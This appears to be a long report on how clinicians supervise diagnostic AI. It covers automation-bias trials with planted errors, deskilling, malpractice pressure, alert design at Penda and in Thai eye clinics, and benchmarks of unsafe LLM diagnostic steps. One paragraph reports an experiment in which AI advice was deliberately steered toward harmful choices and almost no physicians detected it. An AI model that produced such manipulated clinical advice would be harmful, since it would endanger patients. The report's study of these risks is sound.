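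Later researchers planted the errors themselves, so they knew which advice was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assessed mammograms alongside 40 suggestions from a purported AI system, 12 of which were wrong. The least experienced radiologists assessed about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from about 82% to about 46%. The same review describes an eye-tracking study in which readers' accuracy also fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer, which is an omission error.

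Clinicians may find an LLM's advice harder to reject than a mark on an image, because the advice comes with reasons. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that tested this in Pakistan in the summer of 2025.

The 44 physicians in that trial had completed a 20-hour course on LLMs, which covered how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Assessors who did not know which group each physician was in scored their diagnostic reasoning. Physicians given the faulty advice averaged 73.3% and the others averaged 84.9%; after adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points.

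The gap on the three cases with faulty advice was probably about 28 points, twice the 14-point gap across all six. This assumes that the two groups did equally well on the other three cases, where both received sound advice. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so some physicians never saw the errors. Because every physician in the trial had access to the model, the trial cannot show whether faulty advice was worse than no advice.

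*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made accuracy significantly lower than it was without AI. Correct advice made a right decision ten times as likely, though this presumably refers to the odds, because a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold.

*Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* by Hudes summarises a 2026 preprint in which researchers gave 225 physicians written cases from neurological intensive care, with AI advice attached. When the researchers had deliberately steered the advice towards a harmful choice, physicians made a harmful decision 49.4% of the time, compared with 2.0% when the advice was sound. Only two of the 225 detected the manipulation. Advice designed to mislead may be more persuasive than an ordinary mistake, so 49.4% is a poor estimate of how often physicians would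 miss a typical error.

Physicians do better when the interface flags which recommendations to check. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, another 2026 preprint, reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). However, the ratings came from three other LLMs, so some physicians may have deferred to those models instead, and a mistake shared by all four models could still get a green light.

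These experiments differ from hospital work in ways that could understate or overstate how often clinicians catch errors. Participants had no real patient to protect, so they may have taken less care. But in two of the trials, half of the recommendations were wrong, which gave physicians far more reason for suspicion than a system that errs once in 50 cases would.

Evidence from practice is less worrying. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, examined whether doctors copied the chatbot's assessments. A classification program could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not, and the two groups' diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is good evidence against wholesale copying. But the researchers did not plant errors, so the trial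 cannot show whether doctors would have caught them.

### Correct advice that doctors do not use

Clinicians also fail to benefit from correct advice. In Kenya, they fully followed fewer than one in five red alerts, although experts judged most of the advice sound. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found a similar problem in a randomised trial with doctors in family, internal and emergency medicine. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

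A doctor who had copied GPT-4's answers would therefore have done better than most of her colleagues, which shows that access to an accurate model is not enough to make a doctor accurate. This does not mean that she should copy its answers in a clinic, because somebody had already examined these patients and written down the relevant facts.

The ALLIANCE trial found the same difficulty with Prof. Valmed, an LLM-based system that European regulators have cleared for medical diagnosis. According to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026), 82 physicians at seven hospitals in two countries diagnosed difficult rheumatology cases before and after consulting either Prof. Valmed or conventional sources. The control group could use anything except LLMs, according to the trial's registry entry, copied on Syfrah.

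| | With Prof. Valmed | With conventional sources |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis before consulting | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Correct diagnosis after consulting | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

The AI tool Prof. Valmed saved nearly two minutes per case without improving diagnostic accuracy. One reason is that the tool itself was often wrong. On its own, it ranked the correct diagnosis first in 33.3% of cases and in its top three in 47.6%, according to ACDIS's *AI tool quicker, not more accurate than humans when diagnosing rheum disease*.

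Even so, a perfect supervisor could have gained more from the software. Physicians who kept every correct diagnosis they began with and adopted every correct first choice from the software would have scored between 33.3%, if the software was right about all the cases they had already solved, and 55.5%, if it was right only about other cases. The physicians scored 33.3%. Either the software was right about every case they had already solved, so they could not have scored higher this way, or they missed some of its correct answers or gave up some of their own.

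The time saved is a benefit if accuracy stays the same, because a busy clinic could use it for other patients. But the physicians using Prof. Valmed rated its support more highly than the control group rated theirs, and the researchers reported overconfidence and a worrying level of reliance on the software. A hospital that relied on a staff survey to evaluate the system would be misled. The results are preliminary because the preprint has not undergone peer review, as RheumNow notes.

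### Loss of skill

Supervising diagnostic software requires skills that clinicians may lose if the software does more of the diagnosis. A review cited in *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* describes this as a gradual, long-term risk, because doctors get less practice at diagnosis. Trainees may never acquire the skills. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that LLM support can improve trainees' immediate performance while making them come up with their own hypotheses less often.

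The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual quality measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. A 2025 Polish study measured this rate in examinations done without AI, before and after doctors began using AI routinely. The rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

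A before-and-after comparison cannot establish that AI caused the fall in adenoma detection. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, particularly if doctors preferred to use the software on patients they were worried about. Staff, equipment or workload may also have changed. If AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have kept their skill but searched less carefully without the software because they had grown used to its help. That would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. A stronger study would introduce AI at different clinics in a random order and regularly test the doctors without it.

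The October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, which covers literature up to that August, still relies on this one study for its evidence of lost skill and treats such loss as a hypothesis to test. Its author selected studies purposively, so the review may omit a replication by another team.

Any loss also has to be weighed against what the software adds. The same review describes two randomised trials of AI in colonoscopy. The detection rate rose from 40.4% to 54.8% in one trial, with 685 patients, and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other, with 1,058 patients. These gains of 9 to 14 points exceed the six-point fall in Poland, so patients could still benefit overall as long as the software is running. In the first trial, though, the gain was mostly in adenomas smaller than a centimetre, and neither trial measured whether fewer patients developed cancer or died.

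Lost skill among doctors would do the most harm when the software is unavailable or misses something, which is also when a hospital depends on them to supervise.

### What a doctor risks by disagreeing

A clinician who spots a wrong recommendation still has to be willing to overrule it. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, November 2026) describes research suggesting that American malpractice law could discourage clinicians from doing so. The main experiment, led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University, appeared in *NEJM AI* in June 2025.

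Bernstein's team asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in two invented lawsuits (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). The radiologist had missed a brain bleed in one case and a lung cancer in the other, where the patient died. The researchers randomly varied whether jurors heard about an AI system, whether it had found the abnormality, and whether jurors learned its error rate. The table shows the results for the brain bleed.

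| What the jurors heard | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and jurors learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

In the lung cancer case, 78.7% of jurors sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of each case, so the jurors were partly judging her by the software's output.

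If a doctor correctly overrules 50 of an AI's false alarms and wrongly overrules one real cancer, only the cancer is likely to reach court, where the AI's flag will be evidence against her. Jurors who know how often the system raises false alarms can judge her decision more fairly. According to Bettelheim, fewer jurors ruled against a radiologist when they had data on the AI's errors.

The threshold formula from the discussion of cost shows how this could affect her decisions. Suppose that a missed case costs the doctor herself 99 times as much as an unnecessary scan, so that she orders a scan whenever the risk exceeds 1%. If the AI has flagged the patient, her chance of losing a lawsuit over a missed bleed rises from about 56% to 73%, or by a factor of 1.3. If the cost of a missed case rises by the same factor, her threshold falls to:

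1 / (1 + 99 × 1.3) ≈ 0.8%

This is a small change, but doctors may react to the risk of a lawsuit more strongly than the odds justify. Bernstein worries that doctors will practice "defensive medicine", ordering extra scans to protect themselves. The extra scans raise costs and make patients anxious.

The pressure also weakens independent review, which the FDA treats as a condition for exempting some decision support software from regulation. A radiologist who thinks a flag is wrong can record her disagreement or order the scan to avoid an argument. If many order the scan, the hospital's records will show doctors acting on nearly every flag, and a manager could mistake this for evidence that the flags are accurate.

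Mock juries are an imperfect guide to real ones, which hear expert witnesses and deliberate. Courts have also set few precedents on AI in radiology. But Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* describes another experiment with broadly similar findings. The study, of 2,000 US adults, suggested that doctors who follow AI advice to give nonstandard treatment are safer from lawsuits than many may think. That gives doctors another reason to agree with a system, even when it is wrong.

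Patients may also lose respect for a doctor when an AI disagrees with her. Shannon (2026, *In online experiment, AI disagreement increased perceived laziness and uncertainty*) reports that people rated a doctor as lazier and less certain when an AI disagreed. An LLM simulated the doctor in a stress-management session, so the result may not apply to radiologists or surgeons.

An executive at the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company told Physicians Practice (2026) that physicians currently carry most of the legal risk because they make the decision and sign the record. Researchers at Johns Hopkins, quoted by Healthcare Brew (2025), called deciding when to trust AI "an immense, almost superhuman, burden". On 9 November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) voted to seek laws that would protect physicians who reject an AI recommendation. The policy, described in NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks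 Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*, would also make vendors liable when a defective product harms a patient.

Such a law would remove the penalty for honest disagreement, but if too broad, it could also protect a doctor who dismissed a correct warning without checking it. A narrower law would protect only doctors who can show that they checked. According to Bettelheim, Bernstein's team found that double-checking AI results could reduce malpractice risk, although doctors may not have the time.

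### When a clinician and a system do better together

Despite these problems, most published comparisons favour using AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies. Results were better with AI in 76 of the 87 studies that compared clinicians with and without it. Some of the gains matter a great deal to patients, such as finding more abnormalities on chest X-rays without more false alarms.

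A clinician who uses a diagnostic system can do better than she would alone but still worse than the system alone. In the invented example, the doctor got 800 scans right alone and 868 with the system's help, but the system alone got 900 right. To beat the system while still getting 828 of those 900 scans right, she would have had to correctly diagnose at least 73 of the 100 it got wrong, and she correctly diagnosed only 40.

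Results that good do occur, but Strong and colleagues cite an analysis of 52 studies that found them uncommon. Many studies cannot detect them because they don't report how the AI did alone. Of the 67 diagnostic studies in the review that compared clinicians with and without AI, only 36 did. Most of the research measured short-term task performance, often in controlled settings, so the count of 76 out of 87 is weak evidence about patients' recovery.

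To work well together, the clinician and the software need to make different mistakes. In the German screening study, each found cancers that the other had missed. The software also has to be accurate and fit into the clinician's normal work. Strong and colleagues found that frequent false alarms and poorly integrated displays made checking more work.

It also helps if the clinician can check the advice quickly. A doctor who sees a box around a possible polyp can look at that spot and decide within seconds. Checking an LLM's explanation of a rare disease may mean going back through the patient's whole history. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. This may be why the evidence is better for mammography and colonoscopy than for open-ended diagnosis.

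It probably also matters whether clinicians form an opinion before seeing the system's answer. Strong and colleagues describe software for detecting bleeding in the brain that worked best as a second reader alongside radiologists. A radiologist who has already formed an opinion can compare it with the software's answer and look again if the two disagree. If she sees the software's answer first, she may never form an independent opinion. Using the software as a second reader saves less time, however, because she still has to read every scan in full.

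Clinicians' own accounts do not reliably show whether they are supervising the system well. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of German trainees in general practice, most insisted that the decision remained theirs, and one said of an AI answer, "I would never simply adopt it". But three admitted to cases where an LLM's output had put them at risk of being strongly influenced. Strong and colleagues' review included 57 studies that measured trust, and 41 of them relied mainly on self-reports. The experiments with planted errors are more informative because they record what clinicians do when the advice is wrong.

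## Whether alerts and displays can be designed to prevent harm

How software presents a recommendation affects whether a clinician catches a wrong one or acts on a right one. Designers have to decide whom to interrupt, when in the visit, above what threshold, and with what explanation, as well as what happens if nobody responds. Hospitals learned how much these choices matter long before they had AI, when doctors switched from writing orders by hand to typing them into a computer.

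### Computerised order entry

By 2005, studies had reported that order-entry software cut medication errors by up to 81%. *Role of computerized physician order entry systems in facilitating medication errors* (2005) examines errors that the software made easier to commit. At one teaching hospital, researchers surveyed 261 junior doctors, interviewed staff, and watched doctors and nurses use the system. They found 22 types of error risk.

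Some errors came from the layout. The system scattered a patient's medicines across the display, so a doctor could not see them all together. Doctors also mistook a list of the pharmacy's stock for a dosing guide. If a pharmacy stocks a drug in 10 mg tablets, for example, a doctor who does not know the drug well may order 10 mg when the usual dose is 30 mg. The software also separated functions that belong together, which made double dosing easier. If ordering a new dose and cancelling the old one are separate tasks, a doctor who forgets to cancel leaves the patient on both.

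Three-quarters of the doctors reported seeing each of these risks, and the researchers concluded that the risks arose at least weekly. But these reports do not count injured patients, so they do not show that handwriting was safer. *Computerized prescriber order entry-related patient safety reports*, an analysis of 2,522 medication errors, found similar problems: orders that did not reach the right place, wrong doses and duplicates. The analysts could assign a cause to only 403 of the errors.

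Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005), in *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System*, studied children transferred to a Pittsburgh children's hospital for specialised care. They compared 1,394 transferred in the 13 months before order entry with 548 transferred in the five months after it. Mortality rose from 2.80% to 6.57%. Of the 548, 36 died, compared with about 15 expected at the earlier rate. Adjusted for other factors, the odds of death were 3.28 times as high after order entry as before it (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55).

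The hospital had installed the software everywhere in six days, three months after training its staff, according to the commentary *Does Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Kill Sick Kids?* (2007). Entering an order took longer than writing one by hand, and Han and colleagues suggested that delays in getting drugs might have contributed to the deaths. A count of medication errors could easily miss this danger, because a prescription can be correct even if it arrives too late.

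The study cannot show that the software caused any deaths. Something else may have changed at the same time, and the five-month period did not cover the same seasons as the 13-month one. Leaders at a second hospital discussed the problems with leaders at the first before installing the same system. Staff at the second hospital prepared standard sets of orders to save typing, kept a way to get drugs outside the system in emergencies, and stressed that doctors and nurses should still talk face to face. Del Beccaro, Jeffries and Eisenberg (2006), in *Computerized provider order entry implementation*, found no change in deaths in that hospital's paediatric intensive care unit over the next 13 months.

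Other hospitals had similar results. *Implementation of computerized physician order entry for critical patients* found no change in mortality in an emergency department, and cites a study of 1,291 children in intensive care that also found none. According to the paper, only one known study had found a fall in deaths across a whole hospital. Order entry in general therefore probably does not raise mortality. These results do not rule out harm from the Pittsburgh installation, since the second hospital had deliberately avoided what went wrong there.

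### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google's engineers ran into a different problem in Thailand, where clinics could not always supply the images its software needed. The software looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses had been photographing patients' eyes and sending the pictures away, and results could take ten weeks. The software could in principle return a result in under ten minutes, with an accuracy above 90%.

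For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used the system. The developers had set the software to reject any image below a certain quality. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's article *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses had to tell patients whose images were rejected to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, even when the nurse could see no sign of disease. Some nurses spent time retaking or editing images to get them accepted.

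Each image also took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, as Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in the first two hours of a morning, though people had been waiting since 6 a.m.

Refusing to read a blurred image is cautious, because the blur could hide disease, but the accuracy figure leaves out the rejected images. If the software rejects 20 of every 100 images and reads 90% of the others correctly, only 72 of the 100 get a correct answer. Patients whose images are rejected need a second appointment, which means travel and lost wages, and some may never go.

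The team responded by having eye specialists review each image rejected as ungradable, alongside the patient's records, before anyone made a referral, as Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. This spared some patients an unnecessary trip without lowering the quality threshold, but it took up specialists' time, which was scarce in Thailand. In *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a study of 7,651 Thai patients, regional specialists checked every image as a safeguard. The software's accuracy for sight-threatening disease was 94.7%.

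### Alert fatigue and override rates

Hospital alerts more often have the opposite problem of producing too much output. Sepsis occurs in about three of every 1,000 children who come to an emergency department. Suppose that an alert catches 90% of these cases and wrongly flags 5% of the other children. In 100,000 visits, it would go off correctly 270 times and wrongly 4,985 times, so about one alert in 20 would be true. A nurse who has checked 19 children without sepsis will probably be less thorough with the next. This alert fatigue is a fairly sensible response to a poor signal, but it also affects how carefully she checks a child who does have sepsis.

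Hospitals can monitor the problem with the override rate, the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss or do not act on. A high rate could mean that the alerts are useless or that the clinicians are careless, and the number alone does not distinguish the two. In this invented example, two hospitals have the same rate:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Alerts about a real problem | 50 | 50 |
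| Alerts overridden | 900 | 900 |
| Real problems overridden | 10 | 40 |
| Unnecessary alerts followed | 60 | 90 |

Doctors at hospital A acted on 40 of the 50 real problems, and those at hospital B acted on 10. Only a review of individual alerts would reveal this difference. Experts did such a review in the Kenyan trial and considered the officer's response unjustified for most of the red alerts they examined.

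The rate also depends on what counts as a response. A doctor may close a pop-up and order the test an hour later, which some hospitals would record as an override. She may also click "acknowledge" without reading the alert, which a hospital that counts clicks would record as a success.

Even a real change that follows an alert may not be caused by it. Penda could check this in Kenya because AI Consult also ran, unseen, for officers without access to it. Korom and colleagues report that 45–50% of those officers' visits began with a red signal and about 40% ended with one. So in at least 5% of their visits, the red signal cleared without anyone having seen it, perhaps because the officer had not finished typing when it first appeared. Without such a comparison, a hospital would credit those corrections to the software.

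Clinicians' ratings are a poor substitute for this kind of check. Officers with AI Consult gave a thumbs up to 94.5% of the responses they rated, but they rated only 12.5% of responses. In the first weeks of the rollout, they also left red alerts unresolved almost as often as colleagues who could not see the alerts.

### A sepsis alert for children

A commercial sepsis alert for children shows how much an alert's effect depends on the response to it. At two emergency departments in the same paediatric health system, the software interrupted a nurse when a child's score passed the threshold, and clinicians then called a "sepsis huddle", a quick meeting about that patient. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) compares visits before and after the departments introduced the software.

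| | Before the alert | After the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 268,102 | 331,061 |
| Sepsis cases | 741 (0.28%) | 1,114 (0.34%) |
| Mean time to first antibiotic | 112 minutes | 102 minutes |
| Deaths within 30 days, among sepsis cases | 45 (6.1%) | 52 (4.7%) |
| Sepsis cases admitted to intensive care | 87% | 84% |
| Days free of intensive care | 6 | 5 |

Children also received their first dose of intravenous fluid 16.7 minutes sooner, a statistically significant change. The ten-minute reduction in time to antibiotics was borderline significant (P = 0.05). None of the differences in the last three rows was significant. The death counts are compatible with anything from about 3.5 fewer deaths per 100 sepsis cases to 0.7 more. The difference in the last row is in the unfavorable direction, since a child who is doing better should have more days free of intensive care.

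The fall in mortality may partly reflect how staff recorded sepsis, as with the billing codes discussed earlier. After the alert was introduced, the rate of recorded sepsis per visit rose by about a fifth, and many of the extra cases may have been mild. Deaths among children with sepsis fell much less when measured against all visits, from 16.8 to 15.7 per 100,000. But sepsis itself may also have become more common, since the study period began in January 2021, during the pandemic, when children were catching fewer infections than usual.

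The model was less accurate in these departments than its vendor had reported. Treatment still became faster, possibly because the alert led a group of people to take a definite action. The study cannot separate the effect of the alert from that of the huddle, so a hospital that used the software without the huddle would have little reason to expect the same result.

### How Penda designed AI Consult

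Few hospitals publish their failed designs, but Korom and colleagues describe several of Penda's. In the first version of AI Consult, from February 2024, an officer had to click a button to ask for feedback. Penda's reviewers audited 100 cases and found no unsafe advice, but officers used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often did not act on good advice. Penda therefore made the next version run automatically, and both Kenyan studies tested that version.

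The designers first considered running the model when the officer sends a patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the officer had often already explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back was awkward. They decided instead to run the model when the officer finishes typing in one of five fields (the complaint, notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines) and moves on. In testing, closing a red alert also made the model run again, even on half-written notes, which could produce one inappropriate red alert after another. Engineers fixed the fault before the launch.

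A red signal opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, though she can leave her decision unchanged. A yellow signal is a ringing bell that she can open or ignore, and a green one is a tick. The first design had only the red pop-ups. The designers added yellow because many useful suggestions were not serious enough to justify an interruption, and green because officers who saw no alert kept waiting in case one came.

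AI Consult gives a colour directly, without a numerical risk score whose threshold could be changed, so the team adjusted when it gave each colour by rewriting the model's instructions and adding examples. They made missing vital signs, such as temperature or blood pressure, a reason for a red alert because an officer can hardly choose tests or make a diagnosis without them. They made alerts more lenient about gaps in the patient's history. The earlier alerts about these gaps had been reasonable, but satisfying them all would have required officers to document visits in far more detail than was usual at Penda.

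Penda trained officers before the launch, but this was not enough without the later coaching and rankings. The coaches also had to change officers' working habits. Some had been writing up visits so late that advice about medicines arrived after the patient had collected them.

By the end of the study, the best-performing tenth of officers had no visits with an unresolved red alert. Zero is probably the wrong goal, though, because experts in the later trial rated about 4% of red alerts as unsafe or inappropriate. An officer who clears every alert is therefore likely at some point to follow bad advice, or to reword her notes until the alert is no longer red. One officer complained of getting a red alert for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything.

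Two patients died after AI Consult produced red alerts that their officers may not have seen. One was an infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen who came to a clinic during the first month. The tool produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Nobody knows whether the officer saw them, because the pop-ups did not appear reliably and Penda was not yet tracking acknowledgements. The other patient, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, saw an officer in the group without access to the tool, so the red alerts were only logged. Penda's reviewers judged that correct use of the tool might have prevented both deaths.

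When an officer ignored a red alert, AI Consult did not send it to anyone else. A clinic could send unresolved alerts to a senior colleague, as the children's hospital in effect did with its huddles, but this interrupts more people and makes false alarms more disruptive. The second death also raises an ethical problem for any study that hides the software's warnings from clinicians. Researchers need to decide in advance whether some warnings are serious enough to reveal.

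### When no alert appears

As with the stroke software, a clinician can mistake the absence of an alert for evidence that the patient is safe. In *MDEF-AI*, Karraz and Shahin (2026) call this habit "AI Omission Trust". The better the software's record, the more reassuring a clear result becomes. If the patient turns out to have a tumour, the incident report will probably record a doctor's oversight and leave out the software. Their paper is conceptual and does not measure how often this happens.

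In the Penda study, physicians graded visits without seeing the colours. The table shows how often they found a clinically meaningful error, which gives some idea of how reassuring a green tick should be.

| Part of the visit | Ended red | Ended yellow | Ended green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
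| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

The colours were informative about history, diagnosis and treatment, but not about tests. Physicians still found a treatment error in a third of the visits that ended green. An officer who took the tick as approval of her plan would often be wrong by the physicians' standards, though the physicians frequently disagreed with one another.

The tick means that the model flagged no problems, and it lets the officer stop waiting for an alert. A grey label reading "check complete" might also end the wait, with less risk of false reassurance, though this is a guess. If the ticks did make officers less careful, the harm was probably small, because physicians did not find any type of error more often in the AI group.

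### Remedies and what they cost in time

One proposed remedy for automation bias is to have clinicians record their own judgement before they see the software's. Karraz and Shahin cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which this reduced overreliance without lowering accuracy. They argue that it cannot help with omission trust because there is no alert to trigger the extra step, but this is true only if the step is limited to flagged cases. A radiologist who has to record an opinion on every scan before seeing any output is protected whether or not the software raises an alert, though this saves less time, as does using software as a second reader.

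AI Consult already works in roughly this order, since it comments on a diagnosis or prescription only after the officer has typed one. This probably limits blind copying, but officers at Penda often kept their first decision when the advice was sound. Clinicians may find it harder to change their minds once they have committed to a decision, especially in front of a patient.

There is better experimental support for showing physicians how reliable each piece of advice is, since this raised their scores in the 2026 trial of confidence ratings and traffic lights. The lights in that trial rated the software's advice, whereas AI Consult's colours rate the clinician's work. A doctor who uses both systems could easily misread one of them, so hospitals should avoid having both on the same screen. Physicians can read a rating in a second, but they need longer to check the advice it marks as doubtful.

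The evidence for explanations is weaker. AI Consult gives a reason with each colour, but Korom and colleagues did not compare it with a version that showed only the colour, so their study cannot show whether the reasons helped. In the Pakistani trial, ChatGPT's faulty advice lowered physicians' scores even though it included written reasoning. An explanation is probably most useful when it points to something the clinician can check at once, such as a missing temperature. A fluent argument for a rare disease takes much longer to check, and a tired doctor may accept it without checking. Karraz and Shahin also cite work by Jacobs and colleagues in which software swayed clinicians' treatment choices even when its recommendations were poor, and did so more under a heavy mental load, when clinicians are least able to study an explanation.

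Software that gives no answer when the result is too uncertain avoids some wrong answers, but it leaves those cases for someone else to handle. In the Thai clinics, this could mean another day off work for a patient or a few more minutes of a specialist's time, depending on what happened next. A hospital should therefore estimate how many cases will go unanswered and find staff to handle them before it sets the quality threshold.

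Penda's records give the clearest figure for the time an alert system takes. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 minutes without it. The difference was small when the model ran only a few times and grew with the number of runs, which suggests that officers spent the extra time responding to advice. Penda avoided about one treatment error for every 14 visits, so each avoided error took very roughly 48 minutes of an officer's time, and AI Consult also prevented some diagnostic errors in that time. The extra time may well be worthwhile, but an officer who sees 20 patients a day would need more than an hour of it, and a full clinic would have to shorten visits, keep patients waiting longer or add staff.

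## Whether checks made before deployment are enough

When hospital staff first use a diagnostic system, most of what the hospital knows about it comes from earlier tests. Those tests may have measured something other than safety, and even a good result covers only the patients, equipment and software at the time of testing.

### Unsafe steps towards a correct diagnosis

Developers often test an LLM by giving it a complete case and checking its final diagnosis. But hospital care involves a series of decisions, and a model that names the right disease on day four may have recommended sending the patient home on day two. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens.

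One study replayed 300 cases in stages. At each stage, a system was given only the results available by then and its own earlier decisions, and it chose tests, treatment and whether the patient should stay. The cases came from a Chinese cardiology ward, the American hospital database MIMIC-IV and the ASCENT teaching cases. The study tested seven systems on the Chinese cases: GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma 3, two models built for medicine, and two setups in which one model plays several doctors. It also tested four of them on the other cases.

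Another LLM, Qwen3.8-27B, scored each decision for potential harm. A decision counted as unsafe if acting on it could plausibly cause moderate or severe harm. Annotators with clinical backgrounds then rescored 300 of the 1,289 replays. Three people read each one, and senior physicians settled large disagreements. The team used the human scores to correct the totals.

| Cases | Average stages per case | Correct final diagnoses reached through an unsafe decision | 95% confidence interval |
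|---|---|---|---|
| 96 from the Chinese ward | 4.8 | 55.2% | 42.9% to 66.9% |
| 96 from MIMIC-IV | 5.8 | 76.2% | 59.5% to 87.5% |
| 108 from ASCENT | 2.7 | 39.6% | 25.8% to 55.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of its replays of the Chinese cases, but 35.2% of the replays with an acceptable diagnosis included an unsafe decision. It therefore reached an acceptable diagnosis without an unsafe decision in only about 59% of all its replays. The most common failure across the systems was leaving out an urgent action.

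Longer cases give a system more chances to go wrong, which may explain much of the difference between the rows. If each decision had an independent one-in-four chance of being unsafe, an unsafe decision would occur in 44% of cases with two decisions before the final one and 76% of cases with five. No doctors took the same test, so the study cannot show whether the systems were more dangerous than ordinary care. A supervising doctor would also have stopped some of the bad decisions.

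The results depend heavily on who judges harm. Qwen rated 50.0% of decisions unsafe, while clinical reviewers rated 23.5% unsafe, so a developer could halve a system's measured rate of unsafe decisions by changing the judge. When ten annotators rated the same 50 errors, they agreed barely more than chance would predict on whether the harm was at least moderate (a kappa of 0.16). For a hospital choosing between products, it matters more that systems rank differently on accuracy and safety. Gemma 3 reached acceptable diagnoses more often than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but more of its correct diagnoses came after an unsafe decision.

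Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when someone objects to a system's first error. Telling the system only to reconsider fixed 24.8% of 150 errors, while explaining the problem and the right action fixed 73.6%. But a new, unrelated unsafe problem appeared within two stages in 30.2% of the cases with an explanation, compared with 19.7% of those without one. The systems also sometimes kept following a correction after new results made it outdated. Tests of supervision should therefore continue after the first error is fixed.

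### Diagnoses that must not be missed

A doctor who sees a patient with chest pain has to consider a heart attack even if indigestion is more likely. In *Green Shielding*, Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLMs mention such dangerous possibilities. They asked five models 2,697 questions that patients had sent to an online medical service. The models were Google's Gemini 3 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-Reasoner, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and older GPT-4.1-mini.

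Three larger models listed the dangerous diagnoses that an answer should not miss, and a diagnosis counted if at least two of them agreed on it. The five models mentioned between 27% and 44% of these diagnoses. GPT-5-mini mentioned the most, but it also gave the longest answers, with an average of 7.5 possible diagnoses. The physicians who had replied to the patients mentioned 16.7% of the dangerous diagnoses and gave an average of 2.2 possible diagnoses.

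The physicians were writing to a patient and may have ruled out a dangerous disease without mentioning it, so their low score does not mean they were careless. The reference lists also have gaps. Two clinicians checked the lists for 50 questions, and in ten cases both thought a dangerous diagnosis was missing.

Telling a model to include dangerous possibilities can make it miss fewer of them, but it can also make its answers less useful. When Li and colleagues did this with GPT-4.1-mini, it mentioned more dangerous diagnoses, but its average list grew from 3.76 diagnoses to 8.42, and they judged the longer lists much less useful. A patient or doctor who has to consider eight diseases for every headache may stop reading, as nurses do when they get too many alerts. A benchmark that counted only the dangerous diagnoses mentioned would have scored the change as an improvement.

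Wording also made a large difference. When the researchers rewrote each patient's message as a neutral case summary, GPT-5-mini's coverage of dangerous diagnoses fell from 44.3% to 25.3%. This may be partly because every rewritten message ended by asking for the single most likely diagnosis, which encourages a shorter answer. A hospital that tests a model on neutral summaries could get quite different results when patients or busy clinicians type the questions.

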